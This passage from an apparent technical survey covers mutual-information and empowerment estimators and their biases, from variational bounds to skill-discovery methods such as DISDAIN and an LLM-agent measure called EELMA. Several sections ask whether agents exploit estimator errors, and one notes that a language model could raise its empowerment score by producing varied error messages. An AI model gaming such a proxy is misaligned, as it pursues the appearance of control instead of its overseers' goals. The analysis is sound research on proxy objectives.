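$$I(A;S') = \underbrace{H(A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a \mid s')\big]}_{\hat{I}_{\text{BA}}} + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s')\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s')\big)\Big].$$

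A KL divergence is never negative, so $\hat{I}_{\text{BA}} \leq I(A;S')$. The gap is the average divergence of the discriminator's guesses from the true probabilities, and it is zero only when the guesses match those probabilities exactly.

On the slippery floor, where each action works 70% of the time, the true mutual information is 0.64 bits when the agent picks its four actions equally often. A discriminator that gives the matching action a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each yields this value. One that always gives every action 0.25 yields 0 bits. An overconfident discriminator, which gives the matching action 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, yields $-0.02$ bits, although it guesses the right action as often as the first discriminator.

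The derivation doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. For any policy $\pi$ and any discriminator fixed before the samples arrive, the expected value of the estimate on fresh samples from $\pi$ cannot exceed that policy's true mutual information:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{I}_{\text{BA}}(\pi, q)\big] \leq I(\pi) \leq \text{capacity}.$$

Even a perfect search over policies can't find one whose expected estimate is too high, but a particular batch of samples can still give too high a value by chance. The gap between the estimate and the true value can also differ between policies, so the estimate may rank them wrongly. For example, it may undervalue a place where the agent has a lot of control because the discriminator has not yet learned to recognise the results.

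### How an estimate loses this protection

The guarantee fails if the estimate reuses the discriminator's training samples. Suppose an agent takes 200 random actions in front of the 100-pixel screen of static. The pictures are almost certainly all different, so a large network can memorise which action went with each one and guess all 200 correctly. The estimate is then 2 bits, but the true value is 0. On new pictures, the network would give a high probability to the wrong action three times in four, and the estimate would be negative.

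Counting has the same fault, because the best discriminator for a given set of counts uses the observed frequencies, and the value it gives on those same samples is exactly the counting estimate. The guarantee also doesn't cover samples from an earlier policy, because the inequality applies to a policy and its own data.

A learned marginal can also cause overestimates. A marginal is the distribution of one variable on its own, such as that of the next state averaged over all actions. Suppose the agent knows the true dynamics $p(s' \mid s,a)$ but has to learn the average distribution $q(s' \mid s)$. Then, as Poole and colleagues show,

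$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{q(s' \mid s)}\right] = I(A;S' \mid s) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The divergence is now added to the true mutual information, so the estimate is too high unless the learned marginal is exactly right. In the cell where every action moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell, the true mutual information is zero, but a learned marginal that gives one neighbour a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each produces an estimate of 0.62 bits.

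The marginal distribution over actions must also be conditioned on the starting state. Suppose an agent always goes north in the kitchen and always south in the hall, and spends half its time in each. Its action never varies within a room, so the mutual information between its action and the next state is zero in both. A discriminator that is given the room predicts the action correctly every time. If the estimate uses the agent's average behaviour, half north and half south, as the marginal, the result is 1 bit. In general, using $p(a)$ where the formula needs $p(a \mid s)$ adds $I(A;S)$, the mutual information between the action and the starting state.

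A wrong value for the entropy term $H(A)$ can also distort the estimate. If a program assumes that the agent picks its four actions equally often, it sets $H(A)$ to 2 bits. If the policy in fact always takes the same action, the discriminator soon predicts it with certainty, and the estimate is 2 bits instead of 0. Poole and colleagues note that variables can be compared without knowing this entropy, because the same constant applies to all of them. For an agent, that works only if it chooses its actions in the same way in every state it compares.

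Some methods learn both the probability of the next state given the action, $q_1(s' \mid s,a)$, and the probability without it, $q_2(s' \mid s)$, and use the difference between their logarithms. The expected value is

$$I(A;S' \mid s) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q_2(\cdot \mid s)\big) - \mathbb{E}_a\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,q_1(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

When mutual information is estimated by subtracting one model's entropy estimate from another's, the two models' errors enter with opposite signs, so the result can be too high or too low. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, acknowledge this but still recommend this method because it can be accurate even when the true value is large. In one test, they paired news articles at random, so the true value should have been about zero, but the estimate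 was $-2.38$ bits.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, also found a weakness when mutual information is low. They tested whether estimates for images obeyed basic rules, for example that independent images share no information, and methods that learn the probabilities separately did poorly. For an agent, low mutual information means little control, so these methods may be least reliable where overestimating control matters most.

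### Estimators that score pairs

A discriminator must assign probabilities that add up to one over all possible guesses, which is difficult for long action sequences or images. Another approach is to train a network, called a critic, to give each pair $(a, s')$ a score $T(a,s')$. The score should be high for real pairs, in which the action led to the state, and low for shuffled pairs, which combine an action with a state from another trial.

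The Donsker–Varadhan bound turns these scores into a lower bound:

$$I(A;S') \geq \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T}\big].$$

Poole and colleagues derive this bound from Barber and Agakov's by using the discriminator $q(a \mid s') = p(a)\,e^{T(a,s')}/Z(s')$, where $Z(s')$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The bound is exact when $T = \log r$, where $r$ is a pair's probability among real pairs divided by its probability among shuffled pairs. In the example of two switches and two lamps, $r$ is 2 for a matching pair and 0 for any other. All real pairs match, so the first term is 1 bit. Half of the shuffled pairs match, so the average of $e^T$ is 1 and the second term is zero.

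MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, trains a critic with this bound and estimates both averages from samples. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, and MINE subtracts this logarithm, so the error raises its estimate on average. If four of ten shuffled pairs match instead of five, the average of $e^T$ is 0.8 and the estimate is 1.32 bits. If six match, the estimate is 0.74 bits. These two estimates average 1.03 bits, slightly above the true value. Poole and colleagues conclude that the sampled value is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information.

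The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids this problem by removing the logarithm:

$$I(A;S') \geq \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T-1}\big].$$

Sample averages now give the right value of the bound on average, so the expected estimate on fresh samples can't exceed the truth. The individual estimates, however, can vary enormously. Song and Ermon prove that even with a perfect critic and $n$ shuffled pairs, the variance is at least

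$$\frac{e^{I} - 1}{n},$$

with $I$ in nats. The reason is that the average of $r$ over shuffled pairs is 1, while the average of $r^2$ over them equals the average of $r$ over real pairs, which is at least $e^{I}$. The same limit applies to MINE when $n$ is large.

On Klyubin and colleagues' open grid, if all 61 reachable cells are equally likely, one in 61 shuffled pairs matches on average, with a ratio of 61. With $n$ shuffled pairs, the variance of the NWJ estimate is $60/n$ in squared nats, so 128 pairs give a standard deviation of about 1 bit around a true value of 5.93 bits. Next to the visible box, where the true value is 7.79 bits, the standard deviation is about 1.9 bits, and more than half of all batches contain no matching shuffled pair. Without a match, a perfect critic gives an NWJ estimate that is 1 nat too high and a Donsker–Varadhan estimate that is infinite. For a true value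 of 20 bits, the agent would need about 220 million shuffled pairs to reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 bits.

Song and Ermon's method, SMILE, limits how much any shuffled pair can contribute by clipping $e^T$ in the second term to the range from $e^{-\tau}$ to $e^{\tau}$. This makes the estimates more stable but removes the guarantee of a lower bound. Suppose 256 outcomes are equally likely, each action sequence reliably leads to one of them, and $\tau = 5$. A matching pair has a ratio of 256, but clipping reduces it to 148. The subtracted term is then too small, so even with a perfect critic and unlimited samples the estimate is about 8.8 bits instead of 8.

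InfoNCE makes the opposite trade. It takes a batch of $K$ real pairs and measures how well the critic matches each state to its own action among all $K$ actions:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{NCE}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{T(a_i,s'_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{T(a_j,s'_i)}}.$$

Poole and colleagues prove that its expected value on fresh samples is a lower bound for any critic. The estimate varies much less than the other two, but it can't exceed $\log K$, because the correct pair's score also appears in the sum in the denominator, which limits the fraction to $K$. For a batch of 256, the limit is 8 bits.

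Even below the ceiling, the estimate is too low on average. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, derive a tighter limit, which in bits is

$$I - \log_2\left(1 + \frac{2^{I}-1}{K}\right).$$

When the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE gives at most 1.19 bits with $K = 4$ and 1.93 bits with $K = 64$. The shortfall grows with the true value, so InfoNCE also understates differences between states where the agent has a lot of control. With a batch of 64, it gives at most 4.98 bits for the open grid and 5.64 bits for the cells beside the box, a difference of 0.66 bits, while the true difference is 1.86 bits.

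Ryu and colleagues' alternative adds one more possible output for the critic, that none of the $K$ candidates is the right one. The critic can then learn the ratio $r$ itself, and the estimate is the average of $\log r$ over real pairs. This estimate no longer has the ceiling, but it isn't guaranteed to stay below the true mutual information.

### What a finite sample can guarantee

A researcher might want a stronger guarantee than a correct average, namely a number that is almost certainly no higher than the true mutual information. McAllester and Stratos prove that such a number can't be large without a huge amount of data. Suppose a procedure takes $N$ samples and returns a value that is at or below the truth with probability at least 0.99, whatever the distribution. Then for any distribution and $N \geq 50$, with probability at least 0.96, the value is at most

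$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

With a million samples, this is 32.6 nats, or about 47 bits. A guarantee of 100 nats would take about $4 \times 10^{20}$ samples.

The proof works because a sample can't distinguish a very large number of possibilities from an even larger one. Suppose a person draws 100 cards from a deck, replacing each one, and never sees the same card twice. This would happen 99.5% of the time with a million different cards, and almost always with a trillion. If the person claims that the deck has more than a million cards whenever no card repeats, they will nearly always be wrong about the million-card deck. To be right 99% of the time for every deck, they can't claim more than about a million when no card repeats, even if the deck has a trillion.

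McAllester and Stratos apply this argument to entropy. They keep the most common outcomes of a distribution and replace the rest with a limited number of equally likely ones. The new distribution has at most $2kN^2$ outcomes, where $k$ is a constant that sets the level of confidence, so its entropy is at most $\ln(2kN^2)$. In $N$ samples, the rare outcomes almost never repeat under either distribution, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. A procedure that reliably avoids overestimating the new distribution's entropy must therefore give a value within this limit for the original too. Mutual information between discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either one, so the same limit applies to estimating it.

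They give a similar argument against estimates based on shuffled pairs. Suppose each shuffled pair has a $1/N$ chance of coming from the distribution of real pairs. A sample of $N$ shuffled pairs then contains no real pairs at least a quarter of the time, so it often looks the same as a sample taken without this change. But the change limits the ratio $r$ to $N$, and therefore the divergence between real and shuffled pairs to $\ln N$.

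The limit applies to guarantees, not to the accuracy of estimates, and it assumes nothing is known about the distribution. An agent usually knows how it chose its actions, so it can calculate $H(A)$ exactly and only has to estimate the discriminator's average loss, $-\mathbb{E}[\log q(a \mid s')]$. McAllester and Stratos show that if this loss lies between 0 and $F$, its average over $N$ samples is within $F\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2N}$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$.

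Suppose an agent picks 100 actions, each uniformly at random from five options, so that $H(A) = 232$ bits, and the environment records them all on a tape. A fixed discriminator puts half its probability on the sequence it reads from the tape and spreads the other half evenly over all possible sequences. Its loss can never exceed 233 bits, and here it is at most 1 bit because the tape is accurate. With 10,000 fresh samples, the agent can show with 99% confidence that the mutual information between its actions and the tape is at least about 227 bits, far above the 34 bits that the general limit allows. The agent loses this advantage if it also has to estimate the entropy of its actions.

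### Tests with a known answer

McAllester and Stratos compared several estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, whose true mutual information they could calculate. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps, with 128 new samples at every step. The values are in nats.

| Estimator | Truth 4.13 | Truth 18.41 | Truth 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donsker–Varadhan | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
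| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Difference of entropies | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |

With fresh data at every step, all four lower-bound methods gave estimates well below the true value, and InfoNCE stayed at its upper limit of $\ln 128 = 4.85$. The difference of two learned entropies was close to the true value every time and slightly too high once. McAllester and Stratos used the true values to tune every method, so these are best cases. They add that the first three estimators were highly unstable and that their largest values were not typical.

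Real data sets are finite, so training reuses samples, and this can reverse the direction of the error. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested this with 10 pairs of hidden variables that shared 4 bits of information in total. Fixed random networks turned the hidden variables into pairs of 500-dimensional observations. The researchers trained InfoNCE and SMILE on either 256 or 16,384 of these pairs and tracked the estimates on the training data and on held-out data.

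In all cases, the estimate on the training data started below the true value of 4 bits and rose past it as training continued. The curve did not visibly change at 4 bits, so someone who didn't know the true value could not have told from the curve when to stop. The estimate on the held-out data rose at first and then collapsed to below zero.

Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore propose stopping training when the held-out estimate peaks, but reporting the training estimate at that point. They argue that the held-out estimate is usually too low because the critic was fitted to other data. The training estimate reuses samples, so it isn't guaranteed to stay below the true value, and the rule assumes that both kinds of error are small at the peak. With the correction for sample size, the rule gave $4.1 \pm 0.2$ bits from 256 samples and $3.7 \pm 0.1$ bits from 16,384.

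The early-stopping rule didn't prevent every overestimate. When the true value was 8 bits, SMILE far exceeded it on large samples, while InfoNCE stayed near its ceiling of 7 bits for a batch of 128. Adding random noise to the critic's internal representation and penalizing how much information that representation held kept SMILE close to 8. The worst overestimates came from MINDE, which uses diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. Its two versions gave 131 and 412 bits from 16,384 samples when the true value was 4.

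The good results also depended on having only 10 pairs of hidden variables. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 or 500 pairs, InfoNCE's estimate stayed well below 4 bits even with about 100,000 samples. An estimator might similarly miss much of an agent's control if each action has many small effects instead of one large one.

Tests on artificial data may also be misleading about which estimator is best. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (Lee and Rhee, 2024) uses real images and text instead. It pairs different handwritten images of the same digit, either 0 or 1, so that the two images share exactly 1 bit, and combines several such images to raise the total. With 16 independent sources of information, every estimator was inaccurate on Gaussian data, but some remained accurate on images and text. No estimator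 was best on all three kinds of data, and a larger critic did not reliably give a better estimate.

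## Do agents that maximise estimated empowerment seek out the estimator's errors?

Tests of mutual-information estimators use fixed data. When the estimate is an agent's reward, the agent changes its behaviour to raise it, which also changes the data. The agent might then settle where the estimate is too high. When the estimate comes from a discriminator, however, the experiments mostly show the agent avoiding places where the estimate is too low.

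### How the training works

Mohamed and Rezende train their discriminator $q$, which guesses the actions between two states, on the agent's recent experience. Two more networks then estimate the empowerment of a state $s$. One of them, $h$, gives a probability for each action sequence $a$, and the other, $\psi$, gives a single number for the state. They train together to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of

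$$\ln h(a \mid s) + \psi(s) \approx \beta \ln q(a \mid s, s').$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how evenly $h$ spreads its probability. $h$ gives more probability to sequences that the discriminator identifies easily. The estimated empowerment is $\psi(s)/\beta$, and the agent takes the single action whose next state has the highest estimate on average.

The discriminator's lower bound holds for an average over fresh samples, but this agent acts on the output of a network fitted to past samples. That output can be too high at a particular state even when the bound holds.

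Mohamed and Rezende checked their estimates in three small worlds with at most 400 states, where they could also compute five-step empowerment exactly. The estimator's only input was images of 20 by 20 pixels. Both methods put the highest empowerment in the same places, such as the centre of a large room. For a world of two rooms, the estimates and the exact values had a correlation of 1.00 and an $R^2$ of 0.90. Squaring the correlation gives 1.00, so this $R^2$ probably measures how closely the values themselves matched. In that case, the estimates were off by a shift or a change of scale, which doesn't affect where the agent goes.

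Skill discovery uses a discriminator differently. *Learning More Skills through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) describes the training loop of two methods, Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) and Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN). At the start of each trial, the program draws a skill $z$ at random from $N$ numbered skills. The policy takes $z$ and the current state as input, so it can learn to behave differently for each skill. The discriminator takes the result $o$ and predicts which skill produced it. In VIC, $o$ is the pair of first and last states, and in DIAYN it is each state along the way.

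The discriminator trains on the correct skill numbers, as an image classifier trains on labels. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on the reward

$$r = \log q(z \mid o) - \log p(z) = \log N + \log q(z \mid o).$$

The reward is zero if the discriminator guesses at random and $\log N$ if it is always certain and right. Strouse and colleagues convert the average reward in bits into an effective number of skills, $2^{\mathbb{E}[r]}$, so an average of 5 bits corresponds to 32 skills.

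### Why the agent avoids new places

Suppose an agent has 16 skills, and in a familiar room four of them end in each of four places. Even a perfect discriminator would give the right skill a probability of 1/4, so the mutual information is 2 bits. The actual discriminator typically gives the right skill a probability of 0.233, so the reward is 1.9 bits.

In a new room, each skill could end in a different place, which would give 4 bits of mutual information. The discriminator has no data from that room and typically assigns the right skill a probability of 0.088, so the agent's reward there is 0.5 bits. The agent therefore stays in the familiar room, although the new one would double the mutual information.

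Both estimates are too low. The agent makes the wrong choice because the two errors, $-0.1$ and $-3.5$ bits, differ by more than the true values do. Using a lower bound for every option doesn't prevent this, because the bound can be close to the true value for one option and far below it for another.

A modest number of visits to the new room would train the discriminator and raise the reward there. But the low reward trains the policy to leave before this happens, so the error can persist. Strouse and colleagues call this problem pessimistic exploration. The reward can be low because different skills end in the same place, in which case the policy has to change, or because the discriminator lacks data, in which case the agent should go back and collect more.

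### A bonus for disagreement

Strouse and colleagues separate the two cases with an ensemble of $K$ discriminators. Their bonus, called DISDAIN, is the entropy of the average guess minus the average entropy of the guesses:

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = H\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i(\cdot \mid o)\Big] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} H\big[q_i(\cdot \mid o)\big].$$

Suppose there are two skills and two discriminators. In a new place, one discriminator gives the first skill a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each discriminator's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The bonus is the difference, 0.53 bits. In a familiar place where the skills overlap, both discriminators give each skill a probability of 0.5, so the bonus is zero.

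The bonus estimates how much the discriminators would learn from the right answer, so it is a form of information gain. It also has the usual weakness of ensembles, since there is no bonus in an unfamiliar place if the discriminators all make the same prediction there.

The first test was a grid world called Four Rooms. The agent started in the top left corner with 128 skills to assign, had 20 steps per trial and could end a trial in any of 103 of the 104 states. Without a bonus, agents never learned more than 30 effective skills and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN, they explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, and the best runs reached about 90. These averages cover the best 10 of 20 runs for each method.

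A simple bonus for rarely visited end states did about as well as DISDAIN in Four Rooms, which suggests that getting the agent into the other rooms mattered more than the exact form of the bonus. An ensemble without a bonus helped only a little. Both bonuses slowed learning and made the results more variable.

The second test covered 57 Atari games with 64 skills and three runs per game. DISDAIN increased the effective number of skills in 52 games. The gain was more than 5 skills in 18 games and more than 10 in 6. Using random network distillation (RND) as the bonus instead increased the number in 28 games, about what chance would produce. RND began to reduce the number of skills once its bonus was about as large as the skill reward, and its best weight was close to zero.

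The effective number of skills comes from the discriminator's own reward, so it isn't independent evidence that the agent has more control. In Four Rooms, Strouse and colleagues also counted where the skills ended and tested whether the agent could reach each state by choosing the skill that the discriminator matched to that state. DISDAIN did better on both checks. In a few Atari games, they counted the different positions that the player's character reached during training, and DISDAIN increased this number too.

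### What happens when the bonus runs out

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, criticise the disagreement bonus as a "*consumable* resource". How much the discriminators disagree depends on where the agent is, not on which skill it is using. Once a few skills have visited a new area, the discriminators agree about it, and skills still stuck near the start get no bonus for going there.

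Their own method, DISCO-DANCE, instead picks the skill that ends closest to unexplored territory. It then rewards skills that are hard to tell apart for imitating the chosen skill's actions, so that these skills spread out from a more distant point. The experiments compared the methods by counting how many squares the learned skills reached in mazes divided into 100 squares. The agent was either a point or a simulated walking robot called Ant. The table shows averages over 10 runs.

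| Maze | DIAYN | DISDAIN | DISCO-DANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, empty | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Point, Y-shaped | 69.8 | 87.2 | 99.1 |
| Point, W-shaped | 71.5 | 85.0 | 98.3 |
| Point, S-shaped | 52.8 | 61.3 | 88.5 |
| Point, bottleneck | 52.4 | 61.7 | 86.3 |
| Ant, empty | 72.7 | 70.1 | 98.9 |
| Ant, U-shaped | 46.8 | 45.8 | 68.3 |
| Ant, Π-shaped | 22.5 | 22.9 | 39.0 |

DISDAIN helped the point agent in every maze that DIAYN had not already covered, but it made no clear difference for Ant. These coverage results fit the idea that early skills use up the bonus, but they also fit the simpler explanation that Ant is hard to steer and the bonus never moved it far enough to matter.

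### Rewards that can be too high

Strouse and colleagues found that replacing negative skill rewards with zero generally helped, but the average reward is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the mutual information. An earlier version of their paper claimed that the change made the bound tighter, which they later corrected. Replacing a negative average with zero would be valid, because mutual information is never negative, but they replaced individual rewards, which can raise the average above the mutual information.

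Suppose each of four skills tries to move the agent in a different direction on the slippery floor and succeeds 70% of the time. A perfect discriminator gives a reward of 1.49 bits after a success and $-1.32$ bits after a slip, which average to the true value of 0.64 bits. Setting negative rewards to zero raises the average to 1.04 bits. At the end of a corridor, where one pair of skills reliably leaves and the other pair reliably stays, every reward is 1 bit. The agent would therefore prefer the slippery floor, although it has more control in the corridor. More data wouldn't help, because the discriminator is already perfect. In Strouse and colleagues' tests, any reversals of this kind did not outweigh the benefits of setting negative rewards to zero.

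Estimates from a critic that scores pairs can also be too high. Kumar (2018), in *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation*, estimated empowerment with MINE and added the estimate to the game's own reward for an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent learned to leave the first room and collect rewards consistently, while the same learning algorithm without the estimate collected none.

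Kumar drew the next states in MINE's shuffled pairs from a learned model of the game. If the model's predictions look different from real frames, the critic can distinguish shuffled pairs from real ones without using the action. Suppose the model predicts grey for every pixel of the 100-pixel static. A critic that scores every real picture 10 and every grey one 0 produces an estimate of 10 nats, even though the agent has no control over the screen. Training the critic further could raise the estimate without limit.

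Such an error would be largest where the model predicts worst, so the reward would partly act like prediction-error curiosity. Some of the improvement in *Montezuma's Revenge* might have come from rewarding the agent for surprise rather than control. Kumar reports only the game's rewards, so we can't tell the two effects apart.

To find out whether an agent exploits the estimate, a researcher would have to track both the estimate and the exact mutual information while the agent trains. Kumar didn't do this. Mohamed and Rezende compared the two only once, in fixed worlds. Strouse and colleagues came closest by mapping where the skills ended at several stages of training in Four Rooms.

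### Tighter bounds

*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) describes another weakness of the discriminator's reward. Early in training, all the skills end close to the starting point, so the discriminator can't distinguish them and gives them all similarly low rewards. The policy therefore hardly changes, and so neither does the discriminator. If all the skills behaved identically, the estimate of 0 bits would be correct. But the discriminator would also give 0 bits to skills that spread out, because it has learned predictions that don't depend on where a skill ends.

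The paper replaces the discriminator with a fixed formula. Each skill is a goal $g$, such as a location, and the reward for ending at $s_n$ is

$$\log \mathcal{N}(g;\, s_n, \sigma_0) = -\frac{\|g - s_n\|^2}{2\sigma_0^2} + \text{constant},$$

where $\sigma_0$ is a distance chosen by the designer. Nothing in this formula needs training data, so it is as reliable in a new place as in a familiar one, and it rewards each skill for moving towards its own goal even when the skills still overlap.

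The agent also learns how large its range of goals should be. On a line, doubling the range adds 1 bit to the estimate if the agent can still reach every goal. Missing every goal by $2\sigma_0$ subtracts 2.9 bits, which is more than the doubling adds. For longer journeys, the paper stacks several such policies, and each one sets goals for the policy below it. With four levels, a simulated ant learned skills that covered an area more than 100 times larger than in earlier work.

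A fixed formula works less well in a random world. In *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) tested agents in a world of four rooms where every move sends the agent to the matching position in a randomly chosen room. The agent fully controls its position within a room but not which room it lands in, so it reaches a chosen location only a quarter of the time. A reward for reaching exact locations therefore understates the agent's control.

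An earlier method, Skillset Empowerment, trains the discriminator for each candidate set of skills before scoring that set. This prevents a new set from getting a low score just because the discriminator learned from the old one. However, the method may have to score thousands of candidates, each with a small change to one of the policy's weights. Each candidate needs its own trials, so the method is practical only with a simulator.

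Latent-Predictive Empowerment avoids most of those trials. One network assigns a code $c$ to each action sequence, and another predicts the code from the final state. The score for a set of skills is

$$\hat{I}(Z; C) - \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(c \mid a)\,\|\,p(c \mid s_n)\big)\Big].$$

The first term measures how well the codes identify the skills, and the second subtracts any differences between codes that can't be inferred from the final state. Suppose two skills use different actions but push the agent into the same wall. Their codes differ, so the first term is 1 bit. The final state is the same for both, so the second network can only give each code a probability of 1/2. The divergence is therefore also 1 bit, and the score is correctly zero.

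A separate step adjusts the range of skills using only the first term. Levy and colleagues recognise that, with many skills, training might keep this term artificially high by counting redundant skills as different. For this step, they therefore train a new network that only has to match the codes predicted from final states. In the wall example, this network would give both action sequences the same mixture of codes, so the first term would also fall to zero.

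In the four-room world with an object the agent could carry, Latent-Predictive Empowerment learned a skillset of 8.6 nats (about 5,400 distinct skills). Skillset Empowerment reached 8.7 nats with a perfect simulator but only 1.8 nats (about 6 skills) with a learned one. These sizes are variational estimates from one starting state. Maps of where the skills ended support them, because 1,000 randomly chosen skills covered the reachable positions almost evenly and repeated trials of one skill ended at the same position within a room.

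The method treats each skill as a sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance, so it can badly underestimate control over longer periods in a random world. It also needs a lot of computing power even for simple worlds.

### Channels with a known capacity

Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, do without a discriminator by forcing the world into a form whose capacity has a known solution. Their networks encode images as states $z$ and action sequences as vectors $b$, and they learn a matrix $A(z_t)$ such that

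$$z_{t+k} = A(z_t)\,b + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 in every direction. An algorithm called water-filling finds the capacity by dividing a fixed budget of signal power among the directions in which actions have an effect. Directions with a strong effect get more of the budget, and very weak ones may get none.

This solves the maximisation exactly, but only for the simplified world, where the noise has the same variance in every state. Suppose an action moves the agent by the same average amount on solid ground and on ice, but the variance of the result is 100 times as large on ice. The matrix $A$ is the same in both places, so with a signal power of 1 the estimate is 0.5 bits in both, but the true capacity on ice is only 0.007 bits. More experience on the ice would not change $A$, so the overestimate would persist.

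Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum that the agent observed only through images. The empowerment estimates were "qualitatively similar" to values computed with the true model, and an agent that maximised them swung the pendulum up and balanced it. The agent therefore found a state with high true empowerment, but a pendulum doesn't have the kind of uneven noise that would mislead this estimator.

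### Estimating another agent's empowerment

A researcher can also estimate empowerment without using it as a reward. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* introduces EELMA, which measures how much a language model's actions affect later text from its environment. EELMA trains one critic that receives the current text and the action, and another that receives only the text. The estimate is the average difference between their scores. The two critics can have different errors, so the estimate isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true value.

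The paper compared EELMA with direct counting in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The two methods' estimates had a rank correlation across states of between 0.80 and 0.94. When the same state could appear in different wordings, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits in the grid world and 0.13 bits in the puzzle. Direct counting on the varied text gave errors of 0.30 and 0.44 bits because it treated each wording as a separate state.

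Some of EELMA's estimates were impossible or misleading. It gave an average of $-0.094$ bits when an agent typed an invalid username or password, although mutual information can't be negative. In a test with a copy of Reddit, Qwen went to outside websites in 40% of its trials, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it was failing its tasks. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented many invalid commands and got a different error message for each, and their estimates were higher than those of a more capable model. An agent that produces varied error messages does influence what it sees next, so the fault in these last two cases may lie more in the quantity being estimated than in the estimator.

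EELMA's estimates agreed well with counting, but this was tested only on models that had not been trained on those estimates. A model trained to raise its EELMA score could learn to do so by producing varied error messages.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, do use an estimate in training, but a language model stands in for the human. Their coding assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. For each program in a fixed collection, the method selects the longest continuation $\ell$ for which

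$$-\log \hat{\pi}(\ell \mid \text{program so far}) < \eta,$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the language model's probability and $\eta$ is a chosen threshold. The left side estimates the entropy of the programmer's text from a single sample. Ellis and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, it approximates an upper bound on the empowerment of that text.

An estimate from a single sample can still be far too low. Suppose a programmer chooses one option half the time and otherwise picks one of 32 others with equal probability. The entropy is 3.5 bits, but the estimate is 1 bit whenever the programmer picks the common option. With a threshold of 2 bits, the assistant would learn to make this choice itself in about half of the examples.

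The assistant has little opportunity to exploit the estimator's errors, because it imitates text that people have already written and doesn't search for new text with a better score. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred it to another assistant. The study measured preference and use but didn't test the accuracy of the entropy estimates.

### The claim that empowerment resists Goodhart's law

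One person in an online discussion of AI claimed that empowerment is about as immune to Goodhart's law as an objective can be. The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek control first, because control is useful for almost any goal. If so, an agent could pursue empowerment in place of an unknown goal and still do mostly the right things, however strongly it optimised. The same person conceded that a real agent has to approximate empowerment, and that whether the approximation is open to Goodhart's law depends on the details.

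The argument compares exact empowerment with an agent's possible goals and doesn't address the difference between exact empowerment and the agent's estimate of it. Even if the claim were true of exact empowerment, it would give no protection against estimator error, because the usefulness of control doesn't make a discriminator more accurate.

The experiments give some support for using approximations in simple worlds. Mohamed and Rezende's estimates peaked in the right places, and Zhao and colleagues' agent balanced its pendulum. None of the experiments in this section shows an agent's true empowerment falling while its estimate rose.

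An approximation can also do harm by being too low. In Four Rooms, an agent that maximised a lower bound learned fewer than 30 of 103 possible skills because the estimate was too low in the rooms it hadn't explored. Overestimates can also persist when a method sets negative rewards to zero, compares real frames with predicted ones or assumes equal noise everywhere, but no experiment here measured how strongly they attract an agent. Four Rooms would suit a test of this because it is small enough for a researcher to compute the exact mutual information at every stage of training.

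## What happens when the objective is computed with a learned world model?

An agent with a learned world model can estimate its empowerment without trying every action. It predicts where each action would lead and computes the channel capacity from those predictions. Even if the capacity calculation is exact, wrong predictions make the result wrong. Unlike a discriminator, which evaluates skills the agent has carried out, a world model also predicts the outcomes of actions the agent has never taken.

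### Options that the agent never tests

Suppose an agent starts each trial by entering one of two booths, where it stays until the trial ends. Each booth has four buttons, and the agent can do nothing inside except press them. In the left booth, two buttons turn a lamp on and the other two turn it off, so the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. In the right booth the buttons do nothing, so it has $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

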